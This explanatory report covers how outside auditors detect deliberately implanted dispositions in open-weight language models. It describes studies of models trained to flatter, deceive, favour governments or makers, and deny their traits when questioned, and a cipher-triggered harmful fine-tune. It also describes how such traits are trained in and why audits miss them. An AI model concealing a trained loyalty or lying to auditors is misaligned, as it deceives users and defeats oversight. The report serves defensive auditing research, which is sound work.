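# Auditing open-weight language models for deliberately implanted dispositions

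## What an implanted disposition is and what an outside auditor can see

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Businesses, researchers and hobbyists build on such models, usually without access to their training data. An auditor outside the organisation that trained the model looks for implanted dispositions, which are lasting tendencies that someone added on purpose and did not disclose, such as flattering users or favouring one government.

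In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made one such model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it for download so that others could practise finding its bias. The model identifies itself as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, both of which are invented. Most of its answers are ordinary, but in policy discussions it has a "subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests", and direct questions about hidden leanings rarely produce an admission. A user who read one of these answers would have little reason to suspect anything.

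### Weights, activations and prompts

A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers in those matrices. "Open weights" means that the developer has published these numbers. The developer doesn't have to release the training data as well, and usually keeps it private.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and the base model is the model that someone started from. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is therefore the base model of PRISM-4, even though Meta had already taught it to chat. (Developers often use "base model" more narrowly, for a network that has only learned to continue text.)

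Training a LoRA adapter is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, so B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, training adjusts about one million numbers instead of 67 million. A developer can add BA into W before publishing, and the download then looks like any other complete set of weights.

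Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. They depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

The system prompt is text that a model's operator places ahead of the conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reproduces one that tells the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". A system prompt can also introduce a slant. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts a statement by xAI's head of engineering that a change to the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, had made it refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. People who download a model's weights write their own system prompts, so they don't receive a slant of this sort, but they do receive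 any slant in the weights.

But the two can interact. Some of the PRISM-4 models learned their trait as a fact about a model called PRISM-4, and their makers report the behaviour when a prompt tells the model it is PRISM-4. An auditor who tests only with a blank system prompt could plausibly miss it.

### Four things that look alike from outside

Every chat model has some character, which its developers shape deliberately. That character is disclosed when they publish what they are aiming for. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and was revised in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it publishes the Spec partly because a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", a reason that matters to auditors.

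Such documents are incomplete. OpenAI's Spec may describe behaviour up to about three months before its models show it, and OpenAI does not try to record every internal policy distinction there, so a trait's absence from the Spec is weak evidence of concealment. Other developers publish less. Finke and Casper found no public statements from Alibaba about manipulation or conflicts of interest concerning its Qwen models, several of which are open-weight. An auditor of a Qwen model therefore has little published policy to compare its behaviour with.

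An accidental trait is one that nobody meant to train in. A well-documented example is the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

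OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI missed a conspicuous trait even though it had the training data, the reward signals and the previous version of the model, and an outside auditor starts from a worse position.

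A disposition is implanted if someone intended it and nobody told the people who use the model. Most of the recent literature concerns one kind, the secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts this with an overt loyalty written into a model specification, which critics and customers can at least read and object to. An implanted disposition need not serve a government or a named person. If a developer quietly trained a model to flatter users so that they kept coming back, the flattery would also qualify.

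A backdoor is also deliberate and undisclosed, but it stays dormant until a secret trigger appears in the input. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a phrase that makes a model write insecure code.

| Kind | Intended? | Published? | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed character | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Accidental trait | No | Not until someone notices | Anything from nearly always to one setting |
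| Implanted disposition | Yes | No | Always, on one subject, or with certain users |
| Backdoor | Yes | No | Only when the trigger appears |

The last column is a matter of degree. The *Research agenda* calls it "activation breadth", and the models researchers have built so far cover much of the range. At the broad end, one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models flatters the user all the time. The Russia-leaning model shows its leaning only in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, and treats everyone else normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a narrower model, which favours one politician, and only when the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. A disposition triggered only by a fixed password would be narrower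 still.

A broad bias can be hard to detect even when no secret phrase is needed to trigger it. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories, using 25 question templates. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The largest effect was 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Finke and Casper argue that nobody would detect the bias through normal use, and that finding it takes statistics over many answers. *AI Integrity* ranks general bias as the least concerning form of subversion because it is "relatively straightforward to detect" in standard evaluations. That is probably right for crude bias, but Finke and Casper's results count against it as a general rule.

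They also could not tell which row of the table the effect belongs in. A company might have trained for it, or it might be a by-product of something else, such as training on employees' writing about their employer. The model might also have come to protect its maker's reputation without anyone directing it to. All three would produce the same answers. Grok 4 presented the same ambiguity in July 2025, when users found it consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Accidental and deliberate traits can look the same from outside, so an auditor who finds a trait needs separate evidence to show that someone intended it.

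### How a trait gets into the weights

A chat model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to make some continuations more likely, and a disposition results when these adjustments all favor the same kind of continuation.

The most direct method is to train on demonstrations. The developer collects conversations in which an assistant already behaves as desired and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the assistant's replies. Training minimises the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where the y's are the tokens of the assistant's reply and x is the conversation before it. Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations that displayed the trait and added 3,000 generic ones to keep the model's behaviour normal on most inputs. That mixture is one reason a casual tester may see nothing odd.

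A trait can also come from documents about the model. For each trait, the same team generated 40,000 texts describing fictional evaluations in which researchers observed PRISM-4 showing it. After training on these texts, the model behaved as they described. This result is more surprising than the first, and it suggests more ways a model could acquire a trait by accident, since ordinary training data also contains writing about AI models and the companies that make them.

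In preference training, the model writes answers, which are scored by human raters, users' clicks or another model. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to write down the disposition, which is how the thumbs-up data could help push GPT-4o towards flattery. Some methods learn from an existing set of good and bad examples instead of scoring new answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used one of these, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), to make some of their models less likely to admit to their traits.

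The effects of preference training can spread beyond the setting the developer intended. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company found that a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality had scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, and some of the model's outputs mentioning goblins were found in the training data for GPT-5.5. The trait is trivial, but it suggests that rewarding a disposition in one setting may leave traces in others, where an auditor might find them.

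### What an outsider has, and what is missing

Anyone auditing a downloaded model can ask it as many questions as their computing budget allows. They can choose the system prompt, write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, and repeat a question a thousand times to see how the answers vary. The developer cannot watch the audit or change the model partway through, whereas the owner of a hosted service such as ChatGPT can do both.

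Besides questioning the model, an auditor with the weights can record its activations, add a vector to them and see how the answers change, or train the model further and see how its behavior changes. If the base model is also public, the auditor can compare the two. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this to a programmer reviewing the 50 lines that an update changed instead of the million it didn't. The comparison narrows the search but does not explain the differences it finds. The same work found internal features tied to Chinese Communist Party positions in a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but Anthropic notes that the method cannot determine whether anyone put them there deliberately.

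The goblin investigation illustrates what an outside auditor lacks. OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs from the training run, checking each reward signal against them, tracking the rate of creature words as training progressed, and searching the fine-tuning data. With only the finished weights, an outsider could have measured how often the model mentioned goblins and perhaps found a direction in the activations that produces those mentions. The outsider could not have identified the reward behind the habit, because outsiders rarely get the training data, the reward signals or the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

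Lack of access to the training data is probably an outside auditor's greatest handicap. Lamerton and Roger found that a language model reading samples of their training set could pick out planted examples even when these were a small fraction of the data, though less precisely as the fraction fell. Questioning the trained model revealed almost nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician it had been trained to favour.

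The auditor also doesn't know the developer's intentions, and with open weights it may not be obvious who the developer is. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries. Any participant could introduce a harmful behaviour, and the length of the chain makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Developers also cannot recall open weights if they discover a mistake. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, but it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was drawing over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. An audit of an open-weight model can still warn people against using it or help them repair their copies.

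### Why researchers plant traits themselves

When an auditor reports that a commercial model is clean, nobody outside the developer can tell whether there was nothing to find or the method failed. Researchers therefore test audit methods on model organisms, which are models built with a known hidden behaviour. PRISM-4 is one of a set of 56 covering 14 traits. Each trait was trained in by two methods, and each method was combined with two kinds of training against confession. Without this further training, many of the models would have admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test easy. Unmodified models serve as controls to show whether a method produces false positives.

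It is unclear how well the results carry over to real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each trait through a short, narrow fine-tune, which may leave clearer traces than mixing a disposition into months of general training would. Their main results also rest on a single base model, Llama, which already had quirks of its own, so an auditor can lose points for finding a genuine problem that wasn't planted.

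Training the organisms can also introduce unintended behavior. In the first batch, a data error taught many of the KTO-trained models to continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's next message. The team found this in 20.3% of the 11,060 audit transcripts it scanned, almost all from KTO models, then corrected the data and retrained the models. If the error had remained, an auditing method could have scored well by identifying the altered models from their invented messages, without detecting a disposition.

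## Establishing where a published model came from

Several later steps of an audit compare the suspect model with its base model, so the auditor first has to identify the base model correctly. If an auditor compared the Russia-leaning PRISM-4 with an older Llama model instead of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the differences would include whatever training Meta did between the two releases. Those differences could easily obscure the effects of the small fine-tune that added the leaning.

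Evidence about a model's origin ranges from a file hash, which takes minutes to check and reveals nothing about training, to a complete public record of the training run. Evidence that reveals more about training is generally available for fewer models.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If an auditor's copy of a model has the same hash as someone else's, the two files can be treated as identical and the audit's findings apply to both, but the hash does not identify who made the file.

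Harmless conversions also change a model file's hash, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean tampering. For example, many people download quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for tracing open-weight models and compares a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with the original. The two files would have different hashes, but the cosine similarity of their sampled weights was 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

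A cryptographic signature connects the hashes to a signer. The developer lists the hash of every file in the release and signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) has published a standard format for signing AI models this way. NVIDIA, which uses the format, notes that it covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer as a unit. The small files matter to an auditor because they often include a chat template that can insert a default system prompt, and a slant could come from that prompt instead of from the weights.

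How much a signature reveals about the signer depends on the key. OpenSSF's format accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys. The last two show only that the signer held a particular key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties the signature to an online identity instead. The developer logs in and receives a short-lived certificate for that identity, and the signature goes into a public log. In the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users specify whose identity they expect, so they still need to know which account belongs to the real developer.

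Adoption of model signing is uneven. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA signs each model version in its own NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has described an experiment with Kaggle, a hub for models and datasets, that tied each model to its author's identity so that users could tell whether an upload came from Meta or an impostor. Hugging Face, the largest hub, displays hashes for large files but leaves signing to the uploader.

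Even if every model were signed, the signatures would not reveal an implanted disposition. Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training and checking it at every later step lets users trust it, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That assumption is reasonable if the worry is that a stranger has tampered with the download, but here the developer is the suspect. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, verification shows that the signer is known and the files are unaltered. A company that trained its model to favour a government could still give it a valid signature.

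### What the model card declares

A model card is the documentation page that accompanies a release. It usually describes the model's intended uses and may name the base model and the training data. It is the natural place to start looking for the base model, but nobody checks most of its contents.

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a base model is optional and unverified, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models documented no parent. If a model card names only the immediate parent, the auditor may have to trace several more steps. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation.

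Some declarations are false. In June 2024 people discovered that the Llama3-V project had copied much of its work from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Three months later, comparisons of weights undermined the claims made for Reflection-70B, which its developer had marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune. In both cases volunteers with the right skills happened to investigate. Missing or mistaken declarations more often result from carelessness than fraud, and modelDNA flags a model card only when it makes an explicit claim that the weights contradict.

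### A lineage test, step by step

A statistical test can check whether a model came from the base model declared on its model card, or search a list of candidates if the card names none. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) devised a test with an exact false positive rate in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Training starts from random weights, and traces of those weights remain afterwards. The null hypothesis is that the published model and the candidate base began from independent random weights, so a very small p-value is evidence that they share an ancestor.

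Each layer of a Llama-style model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row in a weight matrix called the up-projection. The order of the units is arbitrary, because reordering them consistently doesn't change what the model computes. If two models have separate origins, unit 17 in one has no special connection with unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place, so the test checks whether the two models' units are in the same order.

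1. Take the up-projection matrix from the same layer of both models, and compute the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Call the partner of row i π(i).
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of hidden units.
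4. Convert r to a p-value. Under the null hypothesis every pairing is equally likely, so r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) follows a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.
5. Combine the p-values from all L layers by Fisher's method. Under the null hypothesis, −2Σ log p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

In a layer with only five units, a model and its fine-tune might give the pairing 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, for which r = 0.9. Two unrelated models might give 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, for which r = −0.3. Five units would be very little evidence, but real layers have thousands of units, and the 7B Llama models have 32 layers.

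Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with this architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for Llama 2 and its fine-tunes were too small to store as 64-bit numbers, whereas the p-value for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, was 0.60. An auditor who flags p-values below 0.01 will wrongly flag 1% of independent pairs, whatever data the models were trained on. This error rate is guaranteed only if at least one model in each pair was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

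The test also worked on Llemma, which was trained from Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's training budget. Among larger models, it confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B. An auditor can't rely on a family name to choose a base model, because the test showed no sign that Meta built Llama 3.1 70B on Llama 2 70B's weights (p = 0.571).

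To check that similar training data would not trigger the test, the team trained two models on the same data with the architecture of OLMo, an open model discussed below. Only the random starting weights and the order of the data differed. After 18 billion tokens, the up-projection test gave a p-value of 0.819, which is no evidence that either model inherited weights from the other.

A positive test for shared ancestry cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. PRISM-4, a fine-tune of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, should test positive against both that model and any other fine-tune of it. The sensible first choice for the parent is the candidate whose weights are closest, but sometimes two candidates are about equally close. For example, modelDNA reports a tie when a fine-tune matches both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral 7B.

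Reordering the hidden units defeats the basic test without changing any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version that matches the two models' hidden units twice, using a different set of activations each time, and checks whether the matches agree. Any reordering should shuffle both sets of activations in the same way. The test's output was close to zero for every related pair of models, even after the team retrained individual layers from scratch. For 141 independent pairs, the outputs were spread roughly evenly. However, this version has no mathematical guarantee about its false positives.

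### Quicker tests and their errors

modelDNA reads only 100–300 MB of a 7B model instead of the full 15 GB or so, and compares four kinds of weight statistics with those of known base models. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose publishers had documented their origins. It picked the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarm on 107 unrelated pairs. That is a good result, though with 107 pairs the true false positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

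In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The group had measured how much the attention weights vary within each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer profiles, whereas unrelated pairs typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. But in *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that this kind of score does not cleanly separate independently trained models from models in the same series that differ in size. A single high correlation is therefore much weaker grounds for an accusation than a tiny p-value from Zhu and colleagues' test.

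Other tests don't need the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that gives the suspect model and its proposed parent the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. It then checks whether the suspect agrees with the proposed parent more often than with each of a set of control models, correcting for the number of comparisons. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. These results depend heavily on the controls. With only four, chosen at random, the share of reported derivations that were real fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on another.

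An auditor with the weights should generally prefer a weight-based test, because comparing outputs can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were more similar to those of the original Llama, which was trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

### Merged, distilled and heavily retrained models

Some models have no single base. Hobbyists often merge several fine-tunes by averaging their weights, so tracing the result means finding which models were merged and in what proportions. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights and the xᵢ are the matching samples from its possible parents, then y ≈ Σαᵢxᵢ, where the proportions αᵢ sum to one.

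Fitting a merged model's weights, y, directly as a weighted sum of its parents' weights, xᵢ, works poorly because the parents are nearly identical. Bin Adil and Aamir first subtract the weights of the shared base, x₀, and fit y − x₀ ≈ Σαᵢ(xᵢ − x₀), which leaves only the changes that each fine-tune made. These changes usually point in different directions, so the fit can separate them. For Monarch-7B, whose author published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. If the merge is simple, an auditor could rebuild the model from its parents and use the result as the base for later comparisons.

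The candidate list has to include the right models, however. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, the fit gave one of its grandparents a weight of 0.44. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to draw up a shortlist. The method compares outputs and repeatedly moves the candidate closest to the suspect onto the shortlist, stopping when the remaining candidates are statistically indistinguishable. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the shortlist contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. None of the models tested had more than 3 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy on larger ones is unknown.

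Distillation is a harder problem. A developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, and if the new model starts from random weights, it inherits none of the older model's weights. Every weight-based test will classify the two as independent. The new model may nevertheless have picked up its teacher's dispositions, and the auditor has no base model with which to compare it. (The word "distilled" does not settle the matter. DistilGPT2 tested as a relative of GPT-2, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³.)

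Provenance tests sometimes fail when a model's structure has been changed. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test could identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, but modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. A tool may therefore report "no match" simply because it doesn't handle that kind of change.

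The test can still link a heavily retrained model such as Llemma to its base, Llama 2. But knowing the base is less useful after heavy retraining, because a small implanted trait would account for very little of the difference between the two models.

### Records of the training itself

None of these tests shows what a developer trained a model to do. An auditor needs evidence about the training for that, and the simplest kind is a signed statement. OpenSSF's format allows optional metadata, such as the training configuration, but a valid signature does not make such a statement true.

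Proof of training is more demanding. Casper and colleagues use the term for methods that verify that a model went through a training process with particular properties. In one approach, the developer logs the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. A verifier then reruns short stretches of training to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next, and confirms that the last one is the published model. Such a log would be much harder to fake than a written statement, but it requires the developer's cooperation, which an outside auditor of a downloaded model seldom has.

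Developers who release their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, provide the fullest evidence of where a model came from. An auditor can search the data for a suspicious slant, or start from a published checkpoint and repeat just the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than repeating the whole training run. The retrained model probably won't match the released weights bit for bit, because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order, but it should behave in much the same way. If it lacks a trait that the released model has, the published record is probably incomplete.

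### How much the training data helps

Someone still has to recognise the problem in the data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how well a language model can do this. The team made five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models and eight harmful ones, using attacks in which each training example looked harmless or was unreadable to a content filter. Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each fine-tune 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The team varied the tools available to the auditor and set the score threshold so that at most 1% of audits of benign models raised an alarm.

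| What the auditor could use | Audits of harmful fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

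The training data was most useful for working out what to ask. One of the fine-tuned models answered harmful requests only when they were written in a cipher, so it looked safe when asked ordinary questions. The auditor learned the cipher from a few training examples, used it to encode a harmful request and got a harmful answer. If the auditor had only been able to question the model, it would have had to guess the cipher.

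These percentages are less precise than they look because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, covering five models. A 1% false positive rate therefore means one false alarm. With all the tools except the ability to run code, the auditor flagged 4.2% of harmful fine-tunes at that rate, but 59.5% when the team allowed 5% false positives. Detection without any false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when another auditor reviewed ten separate audits that had used only the data and questions.

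The attacks also differed from most implanted dispositions because they were meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which is easier to recognise than a slight preference for one country. Lamerton and Roger found that a model could pick out planted examples in a secret loyalty's training set. Their result is closer to the present case and is another reason to obtain the data. But even complete data can be uninformative. Egler and colleagues' auditor did worst on a model fine-tuned only on number sequences from a misaligned model, where the numbers contained no sign of the problem.

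### What EU law requires developers to publish

Most developers will not release their training data voluntarily, but Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It also applies to providers of open-source models without systemic risk, although they are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties.

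The European Commission's template for the summary covers fine-tuning as well as the main training run. Providers are expected to name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most, and to describe other sources, such as licensed and synthetic data, in more general terms. They don't have to list individual examples, so a general sentence about synthetic data could be the only mention of the 3,000 conversations that can give a model like PRISM-4 its trait.

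The person who adds a trait may not have to publish a summary. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A LoRA fine-tune on a few thousand conversations uses far less than that.

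## Measuring a suspected trait by questioning the model

Few developers publish their training data, so an outside auditor usually has to look for a disposition in the model's answers. This is easiest when the auditor already suspects a particular trait. Asking the model whether it has the trait is unreliable, because a model can be trained not to confess, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with many of theirs, and even an ordinary model may describe its own habits wrongly. A better test is to put the model in situations where the trait would change its answers.

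The basic tool is a pair of questions that differ in only one respect. An auditor can vary whether the user states an opinion to test for flattery, or which government the question concerns to test for loyalty to a government. The auditor should put the same questions to reference models, such as the base model or a competitor's model of similar size, because most chat models flatter somewhat and have some political leaning.

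Before reading any answers, it helps to settle the questions, the scoring rule and how large a gap would count as a finding. An auditor who tests twenty topics at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm from a model with no unusual traits.

### Sycophancy

The usual test for sycophancy is to ask a question with a known answer, then ask it again with a user's mistaken opinion attached. Suppose that a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 2% of its answers to the plain question, but in 30% when the user says they think it's Sydney. The opinion has an effect of 28 percentage points:

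effect = P(wrong answer | user favours it) − P(wrong answer | no opinion stated)

An auditor who doesn't also ask the question without the user's opinion could mistake ignorance for flattery, because the model might get a harder question wrong 30% of the time whatever the user thinks. The auditor then subtracts the effect measured in a reference model. If the effect is about 28 points in the audited model and 20 in the base model, the later fine-tuning added about 8.

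A test for sycophancy should use user opinions that give the model no good reason to change its answer. A pharmacist's claim that two drugs interact would be unsuitable, because a sensible model will give it some weight. For matters of taste, the auditor can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare how much the model praises each.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used tests of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Llama 2, an open-weight model, fell by as much as 27%. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests another form of sycophancy by asking models to prove false versions of competition theorems. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted the false statement 70.2% of the time, compared with 29% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But a model that can't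 solve the original problem may not notice the flaw, so the score partly measures mathematical ability.

BrokenMath also shows how much wording matters. When the team told the models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek's rate fell to 36.1%. An auditor who words the prompt slightly differently for the suspect and reference models could easily produce a large gap by accident. The remedy is to use identical wording for both models and repeat the test with several wordings.

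Many requests for advice have no correct answer, so ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), presents moral conflicts from each side. The eleven models it covered, several of them open-weight, told both parties that they were in the right in 48% of cases. Each reply might look reasonable on its own, so detecting the flattery requires comparing the two.

A model can also become more sycophantic over a conversation. SYCON-Bench (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) counts how many turns of pressure it takes before a model abandons its position. Across 17 models, chat training tended to make models give way more readily. If an auditor compares a suspect chat model only with a base model, which has just been trained to continue text, ordinary chat training would account for part of the difference. A clean chat model from the same family is a better comparison.

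### Dishonesty

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a test for dishonesty has to establish what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built the MASK benchmark around this distinction.

1. Ask about a fact in several neutral ways. If the answers agree, treat the shared answer as the model's belief.
2. Ask about the same fact in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else, for example as a spokesperson for a company that the truth would embarrass.
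3. Compare the two. A contradiction is a lie, while a refusal or a vague reply is an evasion.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions, and the model has a consistent belief about 80 of them. Under pressure it contradicts that belief 30 times, evades 20 times and tells the truth 30 times. It has lied on 30% of all the questions, on 37.5% of those where it had a belief, and on 50% of those where it also gave a definite answer. The auditor could report any of these figures as the model's lying rate, so the report needs to state the denominator.

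Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, including open-weight ones from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and even the most honest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was truthful in only 46.9%. Larger models scored higher on factual knowledge but no higher on honesty.

These rates alone are weak evidence of implanted dispositions. Many of the situations assign the model a role and a client, so a model that lies may be following instructions. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would remove those instructions and vary who benefits. If the model then conceals safety problems at one company but reports similar problems at others, the instructions no longer explain the difference.

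The method also assumes that neutral questions reveal what the model believes. If a developer has trained the model to give the same false answer everywhere, the first step records the falsehood as a belief and the last step finds no contradiction. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) reports a related difficulty. It tested lie-detection methods on 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, and the methods failed on certain kinds of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the transcript alone. To detect a falsehood that the model repeats everywhere, an auditor has to check its answers against outside evidence.

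### Matching political questions

Political slant is harder to score because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. An auditor could ask whether China violates human rights, then ask the same about the United States, India and Russia. A model that hedges about all four is probably cautious, while one that hedges only about China may have a slant. But the countries' records differ, so a fair model wouldn't give identical answers, and the comparison doesn't show how much difference is justified.

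Varying the language or the user's identity avoids this problem because the facts stay the same. China's human rights record is the same whether the user asks in English or Chinese, or works in Chicago or Shanghai. If the substance of the answer changes, the model is adapting to its audience.

Outside evidence can sometimes provide a baseline for judging a model's answer. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) reports that Qwen3 gave an entirely positive answer when asked about China's international reputation. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey had found that views of China around the world were broadly negative, though improving. An auditor can conclude from this comparison that the answer left out something important, without first deciding what a neutral opinion of China would be.

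In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) ran one of the largest matched tests. They grouped 13,374 American and Chinese news articles by subject and chose 60 issues, half about each country. They put each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel, with three framings and in two languages. Four models each answered all 36,000 resulting prompts once. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the answers on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative, with a separate label for refusals.

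The results for the issues about China were as follows. The "critical" columns add together the mostly negative and entirely negative answers.

| Model | Entirely positive, English | Entirely positive, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 16.7% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
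| Qwen3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

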